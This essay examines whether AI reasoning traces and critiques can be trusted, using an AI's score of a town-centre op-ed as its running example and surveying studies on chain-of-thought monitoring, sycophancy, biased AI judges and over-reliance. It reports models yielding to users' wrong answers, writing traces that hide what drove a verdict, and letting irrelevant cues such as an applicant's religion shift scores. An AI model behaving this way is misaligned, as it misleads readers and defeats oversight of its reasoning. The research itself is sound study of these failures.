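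| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic exams | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed planted errors more often on the tasks where it was less accurate to begin with. Its original accuracy was 86.5% on the arithmetic, 74.8% on the exam questions and 57.9% on the hard reasoning tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers altered numbers in the arithmetic and claims in the other two sets. They therefore also altered numbers in a harder kind of arithmetic, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those errors. Adding 1 to a number had about as much effect as doubling it. Difficulty also seemed to matter among the exam questions, where Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts", the lowest and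 highest rates of any subject.

The figures for the hard reasoning tasks are probably too high. When two people relabelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the hard-task continuations, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The trend across tasks was still there, as they found rates of 15% for exam questions and 0% for arithmetic.

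The low figures for the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained for reasoning, could mean either that it ignores its trace or that it uses the trace but corrects the planted errors. Jia and Mu lean towards the second explanation, though their human annotators found that the automatic labels overcounted corrections.

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring models because they find that on easy tasks the trace reveals little about the answer, and on hard ones an error takes hold before a monitor can step in. The second problem matters much less to someone reading a finished critique. If the Norvale score did follow from a mistaken objection, the reader could find the mistake and reject the score.

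### Giving a model back its own reasoning

The best evidence from recent commercial models comes from an experiment on flattery. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images, then asked again with a user's wrong answer added to the prompt. They tried five kinds of pressure, from a flat assertion to a claim of expertise. Where a model had given in to all five, they replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. The user's wrong answer stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a new final answer.

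On competition mathematics, this reversed 79.2% of 144 flattering answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 returned to the right answer in nearly every case, and GPT-5.4 Mini did so in half. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, the same treatment reversed only 31.4% of 102 answers. Islam and colleagues chose these two sets because the mathematics requires a derivation, while a model can answer the pathology questions more directly.

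The mathematics result is good evidence that the answer depended on the reasoning, but the restored text may well have stated the right answer near the end, and a model could have recovered by copying it. A stricter test would have removed any statement of the answer and kept only the derivation. Copying can't easily explain the difference between the two tasks, though, because the models could have copied the pathology answers too. On those questions, the models usually accepted the user's assertion even when given their own correct reasoning.

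If judging an op-ed resembles the pathology task, a user who adds "this piece is terrible" might get a low score almost regardless of the reasoning in the trace.

### Why hard tasks might make traces informative

The professor's suggestion and most of the other hints Chen and colleagues planted gave the answer directly. Soon after their paper appeared, commentators objected that a model can use such a hint with almost no reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about it. When a problem takes many steps, each building on the last, the model has to use the trace as working memory. On this view, hint tests show that traces omit trivial things, which is a poor reason to distrust them on difficult problems.

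*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the best defence of traces so far. The researchers used mathematics questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so that a right answer after a clue almost certainly came from the clue. They then made the clues harder to use. One clue, a fake note about a code change, gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model can't easily count them without writing something down.

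METR measured how often a model could work out each clue without a reasoning trace. A clue was trivial if the model could do so at least 99% of the time, and required a trace if it could do so at most 1% of the time. The three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's tests were all trivial. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three in which the model had plausibly neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. A second AI model, which saw the question and the trace but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't.

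These results are impressive, but METR's standard is looser than the one an auditor of arguments needs. A trace passes if it shows the main steps, even if it misstates where they came from. In one METR example, a model that claims to have dreamed the numbers passes because it writes out the right calculation. Models were unreliable by the stricter standard of admitting that they had used a clue, even when the clues were complex. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently.

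Answers that don't depend on the written steps are also easier to detect in mathematics. If a trace fails to solve a difficult problem but still ends with the right number, something is obviously wrong. A low score for a weak op-ed looks reasonable even if the written steps didn't lead to it.

The defence also weakens as models improve, because a problem that is hard for one model can be easy for a better one. GPT-6 Astra already needs its written steps for fewer problems than earlier models did.

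### What kind of task is judging an argument?

A model will probably have to write down intermediate results and return to them when it checks a long argument, such as a forty-page proof or a policy paper whose conclusion relies on an estimate from several chapters earlier. An error in those results could easily change the verdict. The Norvale op-ed has only one statistic and two inferences, so a capable model can probably assess it without notes.

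Even for long arguments, the final score could come mostly from an overall impression, while the objections depend on the written steps. A model might need the trace to discover that two figures in a paper are inconsistent, but it doesn't obviously need the trace to decide to deduct two points for this rather than three.

The closest evidence on impressions comes from Cox and colleagues, who predicted each model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. One task was to judge whether a social interaction was acceptable. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen case that the model would call acceptable ranked above one that it would call unacceptable, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was above 0.99 for all five models on this task, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning made four of the five models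 slightly less accurate about acceptability, but it raised one model's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%.

A predictable answer doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect, since a model could reason honestly to a conclusion that was obvious from the start. But Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while the models were writing, and the reasoning sometimes changed to support that answer. One model wrote, for example, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

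Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested larger models on questions that require more thought, including some from the American law school admission test. Across all their tasks, reasoning models changed their initial answer after writing a trace in 24% of cases, about the same as ordinary models (25%). Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 65%. Some of the unchanged answers may still have benefited from a trace in which the model considered and rejected alternatives.

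Some of Jia and Mu's hard reasoning tasks sound much closer to judging an op-ed. Gemma followed 87.1% of planted errors when deciding whether a deductive argument was valid and 72.3% when judging what had caused an event, but only 16.2% when detecting sarcasm. The human check found that the automatic scoring tended to fail on tasks whose answers are words or option letters, which could have inflated the two higher figures. They may therefore not show how often Gemma would follow planted errors when judging Norvale, which rests on a causal claim.

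Research on AI judges provides less evidence about whether verdicts depend on the written steps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without explaining it first. Writing the explanation must therefore have affected some verdicts, but the comparison doesn't show which sentences mattered. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple changed the labels on summaries, not the judges' reasoning, but they also proposed a way to make a verdict depend on written steps. The judge makes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and must then score from those notes without editing them. This made the judges less susceptible to misleading labels. Telling a model to use only its notes doesn't guarantee that it will, but giving only the notes to a fresh copy of the model would.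 The label could then affect the score only through the notes.

None of these studies edited the objections in a critique and measured the effect on the score. For Norvale, that would mean collecting perhaps a hundred scores in each of four conditions: the original trace, the trace with the inflation objection deleted, the trace with that objection reversed ("the figures already allow for inflation"), and no trace. The averages would matter more than any single result, because an objection that changes the average by half a point would often leave an individual rounded score unchanged. Researchers could do this today with an open-weight model, but not with most commercial models, because their developers hide the raw traces.

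## Checking an objection without knowing what caused it

The fourth premise of the case for trust is that checking the written steps checks the verdict. It seems to depend on the two premises before it, because there is little point in auditing a trace that had no effect on the score or that leaves out what did. But a defender of AI critiques can give up both of those premises and reply that an objection is good or bad on its merits, whatever made the model write it. That reply works for the objections but not for the score, because a reader can confirm all three objections to the Norvale op-ed and still not know whether they justify a score of 3.

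### Explaining a belief and justifying it

Why someone believes a claim is a separate question from whether there is good reason to believe it, though philosophers did not always treat it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton thought that reaching a result by the right method itself supported the result. In the nineteenth century, more philosophers came to think that scientists establish a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with observations, regardless of how anyone thought of it. In 1840, William Whewell called the original insight a "happy thought" that no rule could produce, and treated testing it as a later step. Philosophers now distinguish the context of discovery from the context of justification, terms they associate with Hans Reichenbach, but they still disagree about where to draw the line.

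The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. As Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), so much experimental evidence now supports the ring that the idea's origin no longer matters. Anyone who rejected it because of the dream would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from when better grounds are available.

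Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains what is wrong with rejecting a claim because of its origin. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither depends on who put it forward or why. A politician may adopt a position on gun control only because a study showed that it would win votes, and still be right. Even when a belief comes from an unreliable source, that is not evidence that it is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. To infer from a belief's origin that it is false, you would need a source that is wrong more often than it is right, and Klement thinks those are rare.

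Suppose the word "lobbyist" made the model look harder for flaws in the Norvale op-ed, and that this is why it noticed the missing comparison town. This doesn't weaken the objection, because the op-ed still has no comparison town. The same is true of objections prompted by the author and date labels that sway AI judges without appearing in their rationales.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument about AI advice in general. It says an explanation helps somebody with a single decision when they can use it to check the answer, and calls faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to whether it helps. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and then work out a justification for it. The justification misdescribes how they reached the conclusion, but it may still be a good way to check it.

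A belief's origins do matter when nobody can check the belief directly. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't work through the millions of positions behind one of its moves, so we trust the move because we know a program searched them. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, compares a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they say nothing more, it is reasonable to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. Once a speaker sets out a detailed argument, their identity should matter much less.

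A critique usually contains both sorts of claim. The objection about the missing comparison town is like the benzene ring, because the reader can look at the evidence. The score of 3 out of 10 is more like a move by Deep Blue, but Deep Blue's wins were evidence that its moves were good, and no comparable result shows whether an op-ed deserved a 3. Learning that the word "lobbyist" lowered the score gives the reader a reason to stop relying on the score but, by Klement's reasoning, no reason to think the op-ed is any good.

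### Critics that can always find something

In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), two people are auctioning sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more. Box B's owner pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. The signs are all real, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion if most of them had pointed to box A, so a bidder can learn from the conclusion only who paid more.

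An AI told to find the flaws in an op-ed is in much the same position, and so is a model that settles on a low score and then looks for reasons. The blue stamp is still evidence and the missing comparison town is still a weakness, but how much weight a bidder should give the stamp depends on how the arguer came to mention it.

A companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, has an example that is easy to calculate. A coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer to how likely it is that the coin favours heads is that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Here are three possible rules:

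| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips before looking, and all were heads | 89% |
| Looked for any three heads and reported those | 59% |
| Reported every head there was | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Under the first rule, you have seen three heads, which makes the odds 8 to 1. Under the middle rule, you know only that there were at least three heads, which happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with one that doesn't. Under the last rule, you have in effect also seen seven tails, which makes the odds 1 to 16.

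The middle rule resembles a critic who looks for flaws until some turn up. Suppose the reader starts out thinking that an argument is as likely to be bad as good, and the critic names a plausible flaw in 95% of bad arguments and 80% of good ones. When the critic names a flaw, the chance that the argument is bad becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.80 \times 0.5} \approx 54\%$$

This is hardly better than not asking. A second critic that names a flaw in 70% of bad arguments and 10% of good ones misses far more bad arguments, but when it does name a flaw, the same calculation gives an 87.5% chance that the argument is bad. The compulsive fault-finder is more informative when it finds nothing, which would lower the chance that the argument is bad from 50% to 20%.

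These figures apply to a reader who knows that the critic named a flaw but can't assess the flaw itself. A reader who can assess it learns much more from the critique. Suppose the critic names flaws in 95 of 100 bad arguments and 80 of 100 good ones. The reader checks each flaw and judges it serious in 76 of the 95 bad arguments and, by mistake, in 4 of the 80 good ones. Of the 80 arguments with a flaw the reader judged serious, 76 are bad, or 95%. The critic is as indiscriminate as before, but it showed the reader where to look, and the reader's own judgement separated the good arguments from the bad. This is the main reason to think that selection doesn't ruin a critique.

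AI critics seem able to find something wrong with most things. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on scientific papers, some with planted errors and some unaltered. Asked only for a referee report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 131 definite criticisms of 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, or nearly nine per paper. The study's automated checks found only 12 of these clearly false, though they left some others undecided. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), the developers of an AI critic reviewed 100 of its objections that matched nothing on the reference lists of each paper's limitations. They judged 67 to be reasonable concerns and only 13 to be plain errors. They were judging their own system, but the result is easy to believe because almost any paper has more weaknesses than anyone has listed.

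So the reader has to check both that an objection is true and that it matters. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes AI reviewers that rejected correct computer code, sometimes because they predicted crashes that nothing in the code suggested, and sometimes because the code was slow when nobody had asked for it to be fast. A similar objection in the Norvale case would be that the author never discusses delivery vans, which is true but has little to do with whether takings rose because of the closure.

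A couple of years ago the numbers for AI critics might have been even worse than 95% and 80%. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered published papers to make 391 versions whose conclusions no longer followed from the results. Some of the edits turned a correlation into a causal claim, the same mistake the Norvale author made. They also made versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling. None of the automatic reviewers tested responded significantly more to the broken logic than to the harmless changes in score, tone or number of comments on soundness. Because the study measured only these overall features, it could have missed a review that mentioned the new flaw and dropped some other complaint. Still, a reader who couldn't assess the objections would have learned almost nothing from the reviews.

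Newer models do much better, and the instructions they get make a large difference. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 long, detailed reviewing instructions, it made 69 criticisms of the unaltered machine-learning papers instead of 131, and caught 81% of the planted errors instead of 64%. Models can also be too lenient. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that AI critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones, usually because they accepted the answer's framing without checking it. Nobody has measured these rates for op-eds, and Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, the category that includes a missing comparison town.

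Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument simply because somebody selected it. A reader who supports car-free town centres, and already knows the best evidence for them, can't dismiss the objection about the missing comparison town because the AI was looking for flaws. Selection is mostly a concern for people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side.

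### Strengths that the critique leaves out

Checking every sentence in a critique doesn't show whether the critique left something out. Suppose the op-ed also said that Norvale's takings had been flat for five years before the closure. A 9% rise after five flat years is harder to put down to luck, though it could still be part of a regional boom. If the model listed the same three objections and ignored the flat years, every objection would still be true, but the critique would make the op-ed look weaker than it is.

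*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this sort of choice. One participant, the sender, saw a secret number and a set of clues about it. The sender could show some of the clues to another participant, the receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders couldn't fake clues, but they did better when the guess was high. They could show at most one clue or at most three, depending on the version of the experiment, and the number of clues they had to choose from ranged from no more than that limit to 50.

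When the pool was large, senders rarely needed to hide anything and just showed the best clues. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not enough, so their guesses were still too high. Selecting clues misled them about as badly as hiding clues, and did more damage overall because it was much more common. Requiring senders to show the full number of clues would hardly help, since with a large pool they were already doing so. For the same reason, asking an AI for exactly three objections, or for ten, does little to make the list representative.

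Farina and colleagues told receivers how many clues the sender had to choose from, but a reader of a critique doesn't know how many points the model could have made in the op-ed's favour. On the other hand, an AI critic isn't trying to win money from the reader, and it may give a balanced assessment if asked for one.

The reader has two decent remedies. The first is to read the op-ed and look for its strengths, like a bidder who gets to inspect the boxes. This works if the op-ed is short, but it is less useful for a forty-page policy paper, which the reader may have asked an AI about to avoid reading. The second is to hear from the opposite side as well. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers, one for each box, are almost as good as one honest investigator, and that courts rely on this idea.

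Economists have worked out when this kind of checking should succeed. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that a shrewd listener who knows the subject and what the speaker wants may get the whole truth from a single interested party. For a listener with neither advantage, competition between speakers isn't generally enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. A reader can imitate opposed speakers by asking for the best case for the op-ed and the best case against it. But if both cases come from the same model, they will share its gaps. For example, a model with no information about the research on car-free streets can't cite it for either side.

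One of Fok and Weld's puzzles shows why the overall judgement needs both cases. A person has to decide which of a maze's three exits is closest, and an AI recommends one and draws the path to it. The person can confirm that the path is valid, but this doesn't help much, because another exit may be closer. If the AI drew the shortest path to each exit, the person could compare them. A list of confirmed flaws is like the single path, because it gives only one of the two cases.

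### From three objections to 3 out of 10

Even if the reader has checked all three objections and the op-ed has no strengths that the critique missed, the score doesn't follow from the objections. One reader might start from 10 and take off four points for the missing comparison town, one for inflation and two because Marsden is different, which leaves 3. Another might take off three, one and one, which leaves 5. The trace doesn't include how many points each objection is worth, and nothing in the op-ed determines it.

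Subtraction is probably the wrong method anyway, because the objections overlap. Inflation would have raised takings in a comparison town too, so comparing the two towns would already have allowed for most of it. Counting inflation as a separate fault therefore comes close to counting the missing comparison twice. The objection about Marsden depends on the others, because if the closure did nothing for Norvale's shops, it hardly matters whether Marsden resembles Norvale.

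Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, state flatly that "no objective scalar of reasoning quality exists". They propose that AI systems record the claim, the kind of reasoning that it needs, the evidence, the tests and the verdict as separate items. One of their worked examples takes an argument about music lessons and separates what goes together with what, what causes what, and what people should do. The op-ed divides in the same way:

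- Takings rose 9% in the year after the closure. (Provisionally accepted.)
- The closure caused the rise. (Unsupported without a comparison town.)
- Marsden should copy Norvale. (Unsupported, and dependent on the claim above.)

Chang and Chang propose this record format but haven't yet tested whether it improves anyone's decisions. Still, each of these lines gives a reader something to argue with, unlike a score of 3.

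Some verdicts follow from objections. Suppose an op-ed argues that a closure helped because takings rose by 9%, and an AI objects that there is no comparison town. If takings might have risen as much without the closure, the op-ed hasn't shown that the closure helped. A reader who has confirmed that there is no comparison town can accept that verdict no matter what produced it. Not knowing what produced a verdict is a problem only for verdicts that involve weighing, such as a score, a ranking or the word "weak".

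Those verdicts are also the easiest for a cue to change without making any written sentence false. For example, an applicant's religion changed the verdict when Claude Sonnet 4 weighed the same debt ratio differently in two versions of a loan application.

### Objections that take longer to check than to write

Fok and Weld reviewed studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They concluded that explanations let a person and an AI together outperform either alone only when the person could use the explanation to check the answer. Their main example is a maze, where the question is whether there is any way through. Finding a path may take a long time, but following one that an AI has drawn takes seconds. Many problems in computer science similarly have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

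Finding that an objection is wrong often doesn't settle whether the argument is good. If the drawn path goes through a wall, the AI has made a mistake, but there may still be another way through the maze. Likewise, if the 9% was already adjusted for prices, the inflation objection is wrong, but the op-ed may still be a bad argument. The reader then has to judge the op-ed without the AI's help, and may wrongly reject a verdict that was correct for other reasons.

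Some of the Norvale objections are much harder to check than others. A reader can confirm that there is no comparison town by reading the op-ed once. Checking the inflation objection takes a subtraction and that year's inflation rate, which is easy to look up. "Marsden differs from Norvale" is harder to check. Every town differs from every other, so the reader has to know which differences matter to shops and then find out about parking, bus routes and out-of-town supermarkets in both places. Most newspaper readers won't do this and will accept the objection because it sounds sensible.

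Fok and Weld summarise four conditions, drawn from psychologists' research on groups, under which a person with the right answer to a problem can convince the others. The group must share a way of talking about the problem and have enough information to solve it. The person with the answer must have the ability, time and desire to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct answer. An AI can generally explain an objection about Marsden at whatever length the reader likes, but it can't easily give the reader the background needed to tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one.

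The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have already run into this problem. They paid people for reporting security flaws, but according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), they permanently ended the scheme after AI-written reports drove the share of confirmed ones below 5%. At that rate, they had to investigate more than twenty reports on average to find one real flaw. The false reports could be detailed and plausible, and it may take an expert hours to rule out a report that anyone can produce in minutes.

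Adding more AI critics doesn't necessarily help. The same paper describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some explicitly told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a common encryption library, had a flaw that would let attackers decrypt messages. A single practical test finally showed that the flaw didn't exist. The agents presumably all found the same story plausible, so their agreement added little evidence.

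The objections that take the most skill to check may also be the most likely to be wrong. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, automated checks rejected 3% of the stronger reviewers' general criticisms of unaltered papers, 30% of their mathematical criticisms of astrophysics papers, and 67% of their mathematical criticisms of machine-learning papers. A reader who didn't know the mathematics could not have told the rejected criticisms from the sound ones.

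A critic can do a lot to bring the cost down. It can quote the line of the op-ed that it objects to, show its arithmetic, and link to the price figures. Fok and Weld suggest that even 90% of a path through a maze would save a person enough effort to be worthwhile. The critic does have to consult the sources, however. On the astrophysics papers, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues had built to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. One of the others, Claude Code, could have fetched the papers too, but never did. (Fetching made no such difference for the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.)

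When the reader can't check an objection with reasonable effort, they know only that a critic raised it. The calculation with the 95% and the 80% then applies, and how much weight the objection deserves depends on how often this critic objects to good arguments.

### Why a machine-checked proof is different

In mathematics, a proof can be checked in a way that makes its source irrelevant. Klement describes a mathematician who has just finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether it is right. A good record of spotting mistakes may offer some reassurance, but this is reasoning about the origin of a belief, and it would be less reassuring if the mathematician had been exhausted or under pressure to publish. If the mathematician instead writes the proof in a formal language, a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It then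 doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, an AI or a dream. Readers need only trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Such a proof holds whatever true facts its author left out, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Everyday arguments don't have this property. In Klement's example, a man in a business suit walks into a convenience store, so he is probably going to buy something. If we then learn that he is wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol, the original premises are still true, but they no longer support the conclusion. An assessment of the op-ed is always open to revision in this way, because another fact about Norvale could change how much weight the 9% deserves.

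No program can check the op-ed the way a proof checker checks a theorem, but a reader can check parts of the critique nearly as well. A reader who looks for a comparison town and finds none no longer relies on the model for that objection, so it wouldn't matter if the model were prejudiced against cyclists. The same holds for the inflation objection once the reader has looked up the price figures and seen that the op-ed ignores them. Only readers who know both towns can check the objection about Marsden this way. Everyone else is taking the model's word for it. They are also taking its word that the critique leaves out nothing important, and that the flaws are worth a 3 and not a 5. Those judgements depend heavily on how reliable the model is and whether the word "lobbyist" affected it, and reading the trace more carefully won't settle either question.

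## Whether readable reasoning leads people to trust wrong verdicts

The fifth premise of the case for trust is that seeing a reasoning trace helps readers accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones, even if the trace can't settle whether a verdict is right. In the most direct test so far, people who saw a trace accepted more of an AI's right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but they accepted its wrong answers just as often. That test was small and used exam problems. Few experiments have used contested questions, and in the closest one most readers didn't notice when the AI's reasoning had skipped a step.

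### When accepting a verdict is a mistake

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance by the outcome. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) quotes a definition in which people should rely on the AI when it is right and on themselves when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. False trust is a slightly different measure. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it ignores rejected answers.

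Suppose an AI judges 100 arguments and gets 80 right. A reader accepts 60 of the 80 right verdicts and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The reader has over-relied on half of the wrong verdicts, but false trust, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, is only 10 out of 70, or 14%, because most of the AI's verdicts were right. If the AI had got only 50 right, a reader who accepted right and wrong verdicts at the same rates would have a false trust of 40%. So false-trust figures aren't comparable between studies whose AIs differ in accuracy.

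The outcome definition also relies on hindsight. Readers must decide before they know whether a verdict is right, so whether deference is a mistake depends on how reliable the AI is and how reliable they are without it. The reader in the example handled 70 of the 100 verdicts correctly (60 acceptances and 10 rejections). Accepting every verdict would have meant over-relying 20 times, but the reader would have been right 80 times. It would still be a bad policy for someone who could judge 90 of the arguments correctly alone.

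*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, and says this happened because they followed bad recommendations. That can't be the whole explanation, since a person who always followed the AI would do as well as it did. Anyone who does worse must be overruling it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Five ways of presenting an answer

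In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but in most cases not enough to check the answer themselves. Each saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

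The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five formats. One group saw only the answer, another saw the answer with the full reasoning trace, and a third saw it with a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One group got a rationale arguing that the answer was right, and the other got up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

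| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

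(The last column uses the figures in the paper's appendix, which match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different ones, including 53.8% for the answer alone and 60.4% for the trace.)

With the trace, readers accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often, but accepted wrong answers just as often as without it. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell only because readers accepted more right ones. This supports half of the fifth premise, since the trace helped readers accept right answers but not reject wrong ones.

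Palod and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion. They call traces and one-sided rationales persuasive but not informative, because both make people accept answers whether or not the AI is right. Their data partly support this for the rationale, which raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, but not for the trace, which affected acceptance only of right answers. They also say the two-sided explanation was the only format that reduced false trust while maintaining accuracy, but by their own figures all four kinds of explanation did so.

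The groups were small, so none of these differences is very secure. The paper's significance tests compare each format with the two-sided explanation, not the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating every judgement as independent, puts the rise in accepted right answers between 2 and 28 points. The change in accepted wrong answers could be anything from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise, and the gain in overall accuracy could be zero. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements. The best guess is that the traces helped a little, but the experiment can't rule out that they also made people accept noticeably more wrong answers.

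### When a trace seems helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Readers of the full trace said yes 56.5% of the time. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. When they said no, they accepted far fewer answers and judged 66.7% correctly. The published percentages are enough to recover the numbers behind them:

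| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

Readers who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, wrong ones almost as often as right ones. Readers who didn't find it helpful were much better at telling the two apart. This difference is the strongest evidence for the study's pessimistic conclusion, but it doesn't show in the overall averages.

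However, participants rated helpfulness after deciding about the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. The table therefore can't establish that a feeling of understanding made people careless, but it gives readers a reason not to treat that feeling as evidence. Someone who finishes the Norvale trace thinking "now I see why it's a 3" may be in the same position as the people in the top row.

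### Arguments for and against the answer

Readers of two-sided explanations accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. They weren't simply more suspicious, because they accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

Readers of the two-sided explanation were as accurate overall as trace readers. But out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, trace readers would accept about seven more of each. The two-sided explanation is therefore better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might if Marsden's council were about to act on the critique.

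The two-sided explanation's advantage may not be real. People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided rationale, but not significantly fewer than with the trace or the answer alone. Its advantage over the answer alone in overall accuracy is significant in one of the paper's analyses, but in another the same 7.3-point difference has a range of −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

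It is also a little surprising that these explanations worked at all. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly evaluates an integral by using the symmetry of a function. The case against its answer mostly lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as treating the function as odd when it is even, and never identifies a mistake in the answer. An AI told to argue against a right answer has to write something, so readers need to recognize when its case contains no real objection. For the Norvale score, the case against a 3 might at least include a real consideration, such as the fact that takings rose by a fair amount soon after the closure.

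How much an explanation helped also depended on what readers already knew. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew how to solve the problem:

| Reader's knowledge | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it, given time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

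Each percentage is the share of answers that readers judged correctly. People who thought they knew the solution did best with no explanation, perhaps because a long one gave them reasons to doubt themselves, but few of the judgements fall in that row. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for readers who aren't confident of solving a problem. That fits the middle row, but readers who couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with the trace and had slightly lower false trust.

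Most readers of the Norvale op-ed belong in the middle row, because they could assess the argument themselves if they took the time. For that group, the trace summary was hardly better than the answer alone. Users of the leading commercial models can usually see no more than a summary.

### What other studies of explanations found

The worry that explanations persuade people indiscriminately predates reasoning models. As Palod and colleagues recount, Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct. In 2024, Si and colleagues found a similar result in a study of fact-checking with language models, which had 16 people per condition.

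In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. Supporting details made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than the details did, and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this finding is tentative because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so.

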